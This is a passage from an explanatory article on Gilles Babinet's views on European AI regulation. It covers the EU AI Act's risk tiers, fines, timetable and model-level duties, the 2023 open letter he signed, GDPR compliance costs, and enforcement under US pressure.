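# Gilles Babinet on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

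## Who Gilles Babinet is and what the AI Act does

Gilles Babinet, born in Paris in 1967, is a French entrepreneur who has advised his government on digital policy on and off since 2011. He co-chaired the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French government's advisory council on digital matters, and in 2012 he became France's Digital Champion to the European Commission. He has also argued in public about how Europe should regulate artificial intelligence. His argument centres on the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028.

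### Founder and adviser

Babinet left school at 15, passed the *baccalauréat* at 20 as an independent candidate and founded his first company, which did work at height, in 1989. He has started nine companies. The best known is probably Musiwave, launched in 2000, which sold ringtones and music downloads to mobile phone users. The American software company Openwave bought it for $139 million in January 2006. A later one, Captain Dash, combined a client's own data with outside data such as the weather or web searches, and showed marketers the result on a dashboard. He has therefore run the kind of business that has to comply with regulation, which is relevant when he talks about its cost.

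Babinet's public career began with the CNNum, which the government created by decree in April 2011. He was its elected president until 2012, and under him it worked on competitiveness, online education, funding for innovation and open data. Fleur Pellerin, then the minister for digital technologies, named him Digital Champion in 2012. He returned to the CNNum in June 2018 and became vice-president that July under Salwa Toko. In February 2021 he became co-chair with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, for a term the council announced as 2021 to 2023.

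None of these posts gave Babinet any power over the law, so he could influence the AI Act only by persuasion. The CNNum could publish opinions and reports, but ministers could ignore them. A Digital Champion, whom a member state picks to promote digital skills and technology, has no vote on European legislation. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) amend and adopt them.

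He has also done a good deal of advocacy outside office, and regulation is one of several AI topics he writes about. Since 2011 he has contributed to studies by the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, including a 2015 report on big data and connected objects that examined what regulation would best help the digital economy grow. His own books include one from 2015 on big data, which discusses the ethics of machine learning, and one from 2024 on AI and climate.

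The CNNum ended in 2025. On 12 June, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced its successor at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, according to *Gilles Babinet*, a page about him on the French AI news site ActuIA. Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard co-chair the new body, the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique, and Babinet is not on its published list of members. He spoke at a parliamentary hearing that same month. His role in AI policy since then is unclear, because his absence from the list shows only that he has no seat on the new body.

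### Four levels of risk

The AI Act sets duties for uses of AI according to the harm they could do. This risk-based approach has four levels.

The top category covers uses that the Act bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons).

High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, are the next tier below the bans. They are legal, but before selling one, the provider must run a risk management system, check the quality of its data, make the software record logs, provide for human oversight, write instructions for the customer and register the product in an EU database. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to one of eight sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement, or because it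 is a safety component of a product already regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. A provider in an Annex III area can opt out of the category if it believes its system poses no significant risk, documents its reasoning and registers the system.

The next level covers transparency. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

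All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no duties. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group. That figure predates ChatGPT and is only a rough guide in 2026, but it suggests that the argument over whether Europe "regulates AI" is mostly about a minority of uses, plus one category that does not fit the risk scale.

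That category is the general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Under the Act, a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A large language model has no single use, so a scale based on uses cannot classify it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, and it regulates models by their capabilities instead of their uses. The most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, are subject to extra duties. The chapter covers OpenAI's and Google's models and also those of Mistral, a French company, which helps explain why the subject was so sensitive in Paris in 2023, the year Babinet signed an open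 letter on AI regulation.

### Enforcement and fines

National authorities in each member state supervise most AI systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office now also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both, and AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. It therefore supervises a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model.

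To supervise these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and order it to give access to the system. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Under the amending law, the Commission should also give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the law does not provide a budget for them.

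The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the breach. Under Article 99, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving false information to the authorities carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

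For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. A group with €10 billion in turnover risks up to €700 million for a banned practice, while a start-up with €10 million in turnover risks up to €700,000, because 7% of its turnover is less than €35 million. In 2026 the European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition, except for breaches of the bans.

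These are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose far less. They also exclude compliance costs, which are what a company spends to meet its duties and prove that it has met them. A company pays these costs even if it is never fined.

### The timetable, and what moved

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament adopted its version in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that December. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

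Companies' duties under the Act start on separate dates after its entry into force, and the amending law has since moved the dates for the most demanding ones. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the original dates added where the amending law changed them.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans; duty to promote staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy") | Unchanged |
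| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | The ban is new; the marking duty was due on 2 August 2026 |
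| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in the sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The law postponing the AI Act's duties for sensitive areas took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before they would have begun. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the provisional deal between Parliament and Council to 7 May 2026.

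Its main cause was that technical standards were late. The Act lets a company show compliance by following harmonised standards, which turn a phrase like "human oversight" into something an engineer can check. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities. The European Union gave both delays as reasons, and added that keeping the old date risked significantly raising companies' costs.

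The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable, in which the high-risk duties would start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The delay could last at most 16 months for the sensitive areas and 12 for regulated products. The legislators dropped the need for confirmation and fixed the start dates at the end of those maximum delays. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties will apply then even if the standards are late again.

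In December 2026, then, the Act is in force in a lopsided way. Take a company that sells CV-sorting software to French employers. It may not add a feature that reads employees' emotions. If the product includes a chatbot that talks to applicants, the chatbot must identify itself as one. If the company trains its own general-purpose model, it has owed duties on that model since August 2025, or will owe them from August 2027 if the model was already on the market by then. But the obligations that most people have in mind when they complain about the Act, the risk management and the logs and the registration, do not bind it until December 2027. Even then they will not reach a product already on the market unless its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

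The duty to promote AI literacy has applied throughout, but the 2026 law softened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

The AI Act was still under negotiation in 2023. In June 2025, when Babinet spoke at the hearing, only the first bans and the literacy duty applied, and no company had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. Anything he had said by then about the cost of those rules was a forecast or an inference from older laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

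### The evidence for his views

The best evidence of Babinet's views is the June 2025 hearing, because the verbatim record gives both his words and the questions he was answering, though a witness speaking off the cuff may round a number or overstate a point. A February 2024 seminar survives as a summary, which can show his position but is a poor guide to how strongly he put it, since summaries tend to omit qualifications. The 2023 open letter shows that he was willing to sign a common text, but not which of its sentences he would have written himself. The CNNum's publications are weaker evidence still, because a council can adopt a position that its co-chair merely tolerates. Signed columns would settle a good deal, but those he wrote for the business daily *Les Echos* in 2015 cover matters such as a smartphone levy, which he opposed, and appeared six years before the Commission proposed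 the Act. The letter, seminar and hearing all predate November 2025, so they cannot show what he thinks of the postponement.

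## Risk-based rules and general-purpose models

A law on artificial intelligence can regulate uses of the technology, with rules that apply once somebody gives a system a purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It can also regulate the models themselves, with rules that bind the company that trained a model however its customers use it. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only uses, and in 2023 Babinet joined a dispute over whether the law should cover models too.

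### Uses and models

Regulating uses suits most software, because the same program can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A tool that summarises documents can do little harm when it is used on the minutes of a meeting, but a mistake in its summary of an asylum claim could be disastrous. If duties depend on the use, they fall only on the company selling the asylum product. Mireille Clapot, then a member of the National Assembly, defended this approach at a City of Paris hearing in March 2024. According to the transcript, Ville de Paris' *La gouvernance nationale et locale de l'IA* (2024), she thought sector-by-sector rules would have been unmanageable because new AI applications appear every day.

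The risk-based approach works only if the company selling a product knows what it will be used for, and the developer of a large language model does not. The economist Mireille Elbaum raised this problem at a seminar in February 2024 where Babinet spoke, asking how a law organised around uses could deal with new products whose potential uses nobody knows. The summary of the seminar, OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), records no answer from him.

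Another problem is who can fix a fault. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in *Le Monde*, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) explained that developers first train a model, and then they or another company build it into a system. A law on uses applies only to the company that builds the system. If the model picked up a bias in training, that company is answerable for a defect it did not cause and may not be able to find.

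The member states' governments added general-purpose systems to their draft of the Act in November 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of the models themselves, then called foundation models.

### The letter Babinet signed

That month, as co-chairman of the CNNum, Babinet signed an open letter against the Parliament's text, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Jacquemelle (2023) puts the number of signatories at 150. Most ran or chaired companies, including Siemens, Airbus and Carrefour. All three founders of Mistral signed, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Babinet's signature shows only that he agreed with the letter, so its argument should be attributed to the signatories as a group.

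They began by complaining that the Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They argued that this would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks on the companies that developed or used such models. Innovative companies would then move abroad, investors would pull their money out of European models, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. They compared generative AI in importance to the internet and the silicon chip, and expected the countries with the most powerful language models to gain cultural influence as well as an economic advantage.

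The signatories also argued from ignorance. Since people knew "very little about the real risks" of generative AI, or about its business model and applications, they considered it a mistake to write detailed rules into a statute. The law should state broad principles, and an EU body of experts should apply them, adapting them as the technology changed and concrete risks emerged. They wanted that body to work in dialogue with business. (They also asked for a common framework with the United States.)

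They accepted some regulation: a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before the release of new models. They wrote that these requirements "must be enforced".

This concession weakens their opening complaint. A developer testing a model before release does not know what customers will use it for, so a duty to test applies to the model regardless of its use. The signatories therefore could not consistently object to model-level duties in principle. More likely, they objected to the number of duties and to legislators writing the details.

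### The case for regulating models

By November 2023 the dispute had reached the final negotiations. France, Germany and Italy opposed the Parliament's articles on foundation models, and the talks seemed headed for a voluntary code of conduct instead of binding duties. Fourteen AI specialists opposed this in the *Le Monde* article. They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning; the roboticist Raja Chatila; and Nicolas Miailhe, who works on AI governance. They were answering the three governments rather than Babinet, but they addressed much the same arguments as the letter.

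Bengio and his colleagues argued that foundation models are unreliable, that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work, and that a growing number of products depend on them. If the law did not regulate developers, the companies building on their models would bear almost all of the regulatory burden. Bengio and his colleagues thought this would be unfair and would also harm European industry, which would be responsible for the faults of unregulated suppliers.

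They described the Parliament's proposed duties as a minimum of common sense, already standard in most advanced industries. Developers would have to manage risks, give companies further down the chain complete and understandable documentation, and have independent experts test their models before release and regularly afterwards. They thought a voluntary code could not replace these duties because nobody could be sure that companies would follow it. They also thought compliance would serve as a label of trust and help European developers compete.

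### Weighing the two cases

The two groups described the same articles, one as heavy regulation and the other as common sense, and neither estimated the cost. The concern raised in the letter is reasonable for small developers. Mistral had raised €105 million by the summer of 2023, and a fixed cost is a much heavier burden for a company of that size than for Google. But exempting developers leaves the work to the companies that build on their models. If a hundred start-ups build on one model and each has to find out how it behaves, they repeat the same investigation a hundred times with less information than the developer has.

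The prediction that companies would leave also has a weakness, because the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A developer that moved to California would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. However, developers can launch late in Europe, or not at all, and investors may prefer to put their money elsewhere.

Babinet has since given some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the prediction. In an October 2025 interview, Lombard Odier's *From healthcare to finance, AI is redrawing the fabric of society* (2025), he said that Europe had built a dynamic AI ecosystem in just a few years, and named Mistral, LightOn, Kyutai, Aleph Alpha and iGenius. This evidence is weak because the duties on models had applied for only two months by then, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

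The signatories took ignorance about the risks as a reason to keep the law light, while Bengio and colleagues wanted duties imposed early because designers do not understand their own models. Ignorance alone therefore favours neither side, and much depends on whether regulating too early or too late is the easier mistake to undo. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a bad rule could last a long time. But a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

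Leaving the details to experts also has a drawback, because companies cannot prepare for the rules until the experts have written them. Europe later had this problem with high-risk systems, when the technical standards were late and legislators had to postpone the duties.

The claim in *Le Monde* that buyers would pay for a label of trust is also shaky. The specialists offered no evidence for it, and buyers may care more about price and performance. Their point about dependence on suppliers is better, but it applies mostly to small companies. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to buy a model without contractual guarantees, whereas a start-up with ten employees has to accept the developer's standard terms.

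Judging by his remarks, Babinet falls somewhere between the two groups. At the Ville de Paris hearing, he described the dispute between researchers who wanted a moratorium on AI, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and those who wanted to press ahead. He counted himself among the optimists, but he also said that it was hard to take a position and that governments should start regulating while the outcome was still uncertain. According to the OFCE summary, he believed in law more than in ethics, because company ethics committees never go beyond the company's interests. If the summary is accurate, he would probably not be satisfied with a purely voluntary code.

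### What the final Act requires

The final Act regulates models, so the signatories lost on their main point. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

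Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks the models could create. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act requires less safety testing than the letter called for. The signatories wanted testing before the introduction of "new models", without limiting this to the most powerful ones, whereas under the Act only developers of systemic-risk models have a specific duty to evaluate them. The Act's transparency rules require companies to mark AI-generated content, which is roughly what the signatories wanted on labelling.

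They also got much of the method they asked for. The AI Office resembles the expert body they wanted, although it is part of the Commission and not a separate regulator. A panel of independent scientists advises it. The Act states the duties on models in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). The Office published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

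The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are binding, so a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. Signing is easier, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that it is not a safe harbour, because a company still has to carry out its commitments. This compromise between the two camps of 2023 combines the flexible text that the letter's signatories wanted with the legal obligation that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

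People from both camps contributed to the code. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Mistral took part alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. Mistral signed the finished text, while Meta refused.

### The computation threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

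training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Take a small model with 8 billion parameters and a large one with 400 billion, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

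- Small: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold.
- Large: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 3.6 times the threshold.

With that much training data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The small model still counts as general-purpose, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative level for general-purpose models at 10²³ operations. Its developer must meet the basic duties but not the extra ones.

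At the March 2024 hearing, a city councillor asked whether there were alternatives to the Act's risk levels. Babinet declined to answer, but said he was "assez réservé" (rather reserved) about the Act and found its classification by "niveaux de tokens" (levels of tokens) "assez absurde". He was speaking off the cuff and presumably meant the computation threshold. The Act does not sort models by tokens alone, and the two models above train on the same number of tokens but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

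He did not explain why he called it absurd. One could object that computation measures what goes into a model, not what it can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

There is a decent defence of the threshold, however, because a developer can work out the figure before training starts and there is little room to dispute it. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption, which the developer can contest. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, or change the threshold itself. When it designates a model, it may consider the size of the training data, measured in tokens.

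Club Choiseul Innovation, a Paris business club, had published a related criticism the month before in *Quelle place pour l'Europe dans la course à l'IA ?* (2024), a note that followed a meeting on 31 January 2024. The note concluded that regulating uses seemed likely to work, but that regulating general-purpose models by technical criteria could add a large compliance cost to their development costs. It also linked differences in regulation to the late launch of some AI products in Europe. Babinet was one of five speakers at the meeting, along with Clapot and the secretary general of Google France, but the note does not attribute any of these points to him.

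### Who owes what for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a start-up builds a CV-screening tool on the large model above and sells it to an employer. The tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their careers, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. Elbaum warned of this sort of problem at the OFCE seminar, where she said that AI recruitment can reproduce and entrench recruiters' prejudices.

| Duty | Under a law on uses only | Under the final Act |
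|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check data, keep logs, design for human oversight, register the tool | Start-up | Start-up |
| Follow the instructions and have a person oversee the tool | Employer | Employer |
| Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to the start-up | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Model developer |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Nobody | Model developer |
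| Evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Nobody | Model developer, because the model is above 10²⁵ operations |

If the law regulated only uses, the start-up would have to check its tool for bias while knowing little about the tool's most important component. It could ask the developer what data the model was trained on and how it performs in French, but the developer would not have to reply. The final Act leaves the start-up's duties unchanged but requires the developer to supply documentation, which is the improvement Bengio and colleagues wanted.

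The start-up would probably also want to train the model further on CVs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the start-up becomes the provider of a new model only if this further training uses more than about a third of the original training computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations here. Training on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each uses about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a 50,000th of that threshold. The original developer therefore keeps the duties that apply to the model.

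Even so, the developer does not have to test the model for bias in hiring. The code of practice lists four systemic risks that developers who sign it must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A mother who loses an interview because of a bad score depends on the start-up's checks and on the person who oversees the tool for the employer. The letter's signatories had a point here, because some harms appear only when someone uses a model for a particular purpose.

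### Babinet's later remarks

Babinet has said less about the final rules on models than he did about the draft. In June 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that Europe's digital laws, among which he included the AI Act "dans une certaine mesure" (to some extent), rested on sound principles. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025), records no comment from him on general-purpose models. It was another witness that morning, Vincent Champain, who criticised the Act directly. In the Lombard Odier interview that October, Babinet said that European regulation could be "overly bureaucratic", but he did not mention the code of practice, published three months earlier.

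In the interview, Babinet said he prefers models designed for a specific field, such as healthcare or cybersecurity, to general-purpose ones, partly because they use less energy. A law that regulates AI by its use would be easy to apply to such models, since each has a known purpose from the start. He also described talk of models that surpass humans in every area as a "quasi-messianic discourse", and associated it with Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

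Babinet had told the Assemblée nationale committee that AI was the greatest upheaval our civilisation has ever had to face, and that even if the technology stopped improving, it would bring unprecedented productivity in the medium term. But his preference for specialised models does not determine how the law should treat general-purpose ones, which he complained were attracting the investment.

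## Compliance costs, law and enforcement

Babinet's most detailed criticism of a European digital law concerns the GDPR. When he discussed it at the Sciences Po seminar in February 2024, companies had been applying it for almost six years, so he could point to costs they had already paid.

### The GDPR and the lost point of GDP

Maxence Brischoux, an essayist and senior civil servant, asked at the seminar how large non-European companies were applying the GDPR. According to the OFCE summary, Babinet replied that the fundamentals were good but that legislators had made some mistakes. He said that Ireland and France applied the law very differently, and that legislators had overlooked very small firms, whose compliance costs were so high that the EU had lost a point of GDP. He blamed European institutions, which he said had become too technocratic and wrote laws far removed from how people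 use technology.

The complaint about Ireland is easy to support. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads any cross-border case against it. For Meta, Google and TikTok, that country is Ireland. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after the other national authorities, voting together, ordered it to impose a fine.

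The summary gives no source for the GDP figure and does not make clear whether the loss was annual or cumulative. EU GDP was about €17 trillion in 2023, so one point is about €170 billion. If the EU's roughly 23 million firms with fewer than ten employees had borne all of it in one year, each would have lost about €7,400. That seems far too much for a business such as a hairdresser that keeps a list of appointments. Compliance spending also lowers GDP only if firms end up producing less, because the fee a shopkeeper pays a data protection consultant is the consultant's income.

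*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare its European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Relative to the Americans, the Europeans cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%, as if data had become about 20% more expensive.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries according to their exposure to the European market. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at the exposed companies. Small technology firms suffered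 most, while the largest showed no significant loss.

None of these results can be turned into a share of GDP, because an app that nobody used contributed almost nothing to the economy and some of the sales that one firm lost went to another. The studies also concentrate on what companies lost. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) treats the effects on users separately, and a full account would also include what people gained from better protection. Babinet was probably right that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones, but his figure has no visible support and is not an established cost.

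The European Commission erred in the other direction in its 2012 impact assessment, forecasting that companies would save about €2.3 billion a year. The assessment concentrated on the cost of having different rules in each country and on cutting paperwork, as CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, noted in a paper on the economic literature.

Legislators did take some account of very small firms. The GDPR exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is regular, risky or involves sensitive data. The CNIL also published a guide for small and very small firms, according to a 2018–19 record of the Assemblée nationale. But the exemption is narrow in practice. Paying staff is regular processing, so a baker with one employee has to keep a record of it. Alliance Digitale (2024), a trade group for digital marketing,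 wanted to exempt all small firms that handle no sensitive data. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but it has a good case on this point.

The AI Act could repeat the problem because much of its cost is fixed. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on creating it and about €71,000 a year on maintaining it. Creating the system would cost a start-up with €1 million in turnover at least 19% of a year's sales, compared with at most 0.033% for a group with €1 billion. The Act lets firms with fewer than ten employees use a simplified system, but a provider with thirty staff would not qualify.

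### The French AI Commission

Babinet was working on the same problem for the French government at the time, as a member of the Artificial Intelligence Commission it had set up in September 2023 under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Cédric O, Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral, were also members, and all three had signed the 2023 open letter. The commission published *AI* in March 2024. Its members gave the report their "general approval" and described it as a majority consensus, so Babinet may have disagreed with parts of it.

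Most of the report is about investment and training. On regulation, the members wrote that AI's effects justified public intervention, but that excessive or badly designed intervention could do disproportionate harm to innovation. They also criticised France and Europe for having regulated digital technology too late over the previous two decades, and proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

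Their most specific proposals concerned data. They wanted to add innovation to the CNIL's mandate, change the composition of its board and increase its resources. They proposed abolishing some of the authorisations that researchers need before using health data. They supported the AI Act's requirement that developers disclose what they trained their models on, provided it was as simple as possible to apply.

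The members also thought that the GDPR protects data individual by individual, whereas the benefits of training AI on data are mostly collective. They argued that this mismatch had favoured the digital giants, which can collect data from hundreds of millions of their own users. Babinet made a similar complaint at the seminar, and Chen and colleagues' finding that large technology firms escaped the losses gives it some support.

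However, if the CNIL has to promote innovation as well as protect privacy, it may go easy on a promising company, and the report's summary does not explain how it should choose when the two goals conflict. The members were also somewhat careless about the more extreme risks. They described a 2023 declaration on human extinction, but their footnote instead cites the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development.

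### Law before ethics

Before the AI Act and other binding European laws, many companies offered ethics as an alternative to regulation. David Forest, a law lecturer, told the seminar that France had taken this route between 2016 and 2018, when the debate was about opening up the "black box" of algorithms and the mathematician Cédric Villani wrote a report on AI for the government.

Another participant suggested "ethics by design", meaning that engineers should build ethical principles into a system from the start. Forest objected that ethics belongs to philosophy and that the phrase expresses a wish for regulation without specifying what kind. Babinet went further, saying that ethics committees create, in Marxist terms, an asymmetry in favour of capital. In his view, they explore the limits of what a company finds acceptable but never go beyond its interests.

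Babinet argues that a company's ethics committee has limited power, even if its members are honest. The company appoints them, decides what they see and can ignore their advice. They can probably persuade it to fix an embarrassing fault, but are much less likely to persuade it to give up its main source of income. Babinet described such a case at the June 2025 hearing, where he said that social networks depend on advertising and therefore put traffic ahead of the quality of debate. An ethics committee at one of these companies could recommend a less addictive feed, but the company would lose users to its competitors unless they adopted one too, and only a law could force them all to do so.

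Winston Maxwell, a law professor at Télécom Paris, answered that what counts is fundamental rights, and that ethics by design is a process of responsible governance in which people ask themselves questions. He only partly disagreed with Babinet, because fundamental rights are law, so he too put the final limit outside the company. But he rightly kept a role for ethics inside it, since a law cannot anticipate every design decision. An engineer who asks early on whether a CV-screening tool will penalise mothers may spare the company a lawsuit later. Babinet's objection is a good argument against replacing law with ethics, but it hardly applies to using ethics as a supplement.

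Later in the discussion, Babinet remarked that science fiction haunts regulators and tempts them to regulate through ethics. He mentioned Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which manufacturers build three laws into every robot: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. The summary does not develop the point, but he presumably meant that regulators imagine it is enough to put a few moral commandments into a machine. Asimov himself did not believe this, since many of his plots depend on the three laws conflicting or producing unexpected behaviour.

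The remark is unfair as a description of the AI Act. The Act places duties on companies, not machines, and authorities can fine companies that neglect those duties.

### The trembling hammer

Babinet prefers law, but at the hearing on 4 June 2025 he told the Assemblée nationale committee that Europe's digital laws, though in force, were not fully implemented, "notamment pour des raisons politiques" (notably for political reasons). The United States was in a confrontation with Europe, and Vice-President J. D. Vance kept accusing Europeans of censorship. As a result, Babinet said, the Commission "a le marteau qui tremble" (its hammer is shaking) and hesitated to impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

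He was talking about several laws at once, and his claim fits some of them much better than others.

| Law | Who can fine the largest companies | Maximum share of worldwide turnover | Situation on 4 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | The Commission | 6% | Had applied to the largest platforms since August 2023; no fine yet |
| GDPR | National authorities | 4% | Had applied since 2018; fines of up to €1.2 billion |
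| AI Act | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | 7% for banned practices, 3% for models | First bans and literacy duty only; no fines possible yet |

The 6% is the maximum fine under the DSA, and his criticism was best supported there. The Commission had opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and had still not decided it. The criticism was premature for the AI Act. The Commission could not have been too frightened to fine anyone under the Act, because the provisions on fines did not apply until August 2025, and its own powers over general-purpose models began a year later. Babinet did say that the Act belonged on his list only to some extent.

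Vincent Champain, who spoke at the same hearing, gave a less political explanation for the DSA's slow start. He thought the law seemed effective and that enforcement would build up because its approach was gradual. He was more critical of the AI Act, which he said made the AI-generated video that had opened the session theoretically impossible to produce in Europe. This was wrong, because the Act requires people to label deepfakes and has never banned video generation as such.

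The Commission had also shown that it could act against American companies. In April 2025, six weeks before the hearing, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the power of the largest platforms.

Events since then partly support both men. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million on X, for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate register of advertisements and denying researchers access to data. The case had taken two years. Later that month the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II contre la gouvernance du numérique*, describes the administration's campaign in the United States and Europe as a "croisade" (crusade). American pressure was therefore real, as Babinet had said, but it did not stop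 the Commission from fining X.

Babinet's two complaints about enforcement suggest opposite remedies. The obvious solution to Ireland and France applying a law differently is to have the Commission enforce it, but that would make enforcement worse if the Commission is afraid of the US government, because it would replace twenty-seven national regulators. The recent transfer of powers to the AI Office has made the problem more pressing. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described the proposed transfer as a strategic move by the Commission, and some members of the European Parliament resisted it. Babinet has not explained how he would choose between the remedies. One solution would be an enforcement agency independent of the Commission, since it would have no trade negotiations to protect.

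### Fines that deter

Babinet also thought that the fines were too small. He told the committee that when a regulator fines one of the American technology giants, its share price rises the same day because investors are relieved at how little the company has to pay. Facebook's shares did rise by nearly 2% in July 2019, when news broke that the American authorities would fine it about $5 billion. But share prices move when news differs from what investors expected. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, so the rise shows only that investors had feared something worse or were glad that the case was over, not that the fine was harmless.

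A simple calculation is a better guide. A company that cares only about money will break the law when

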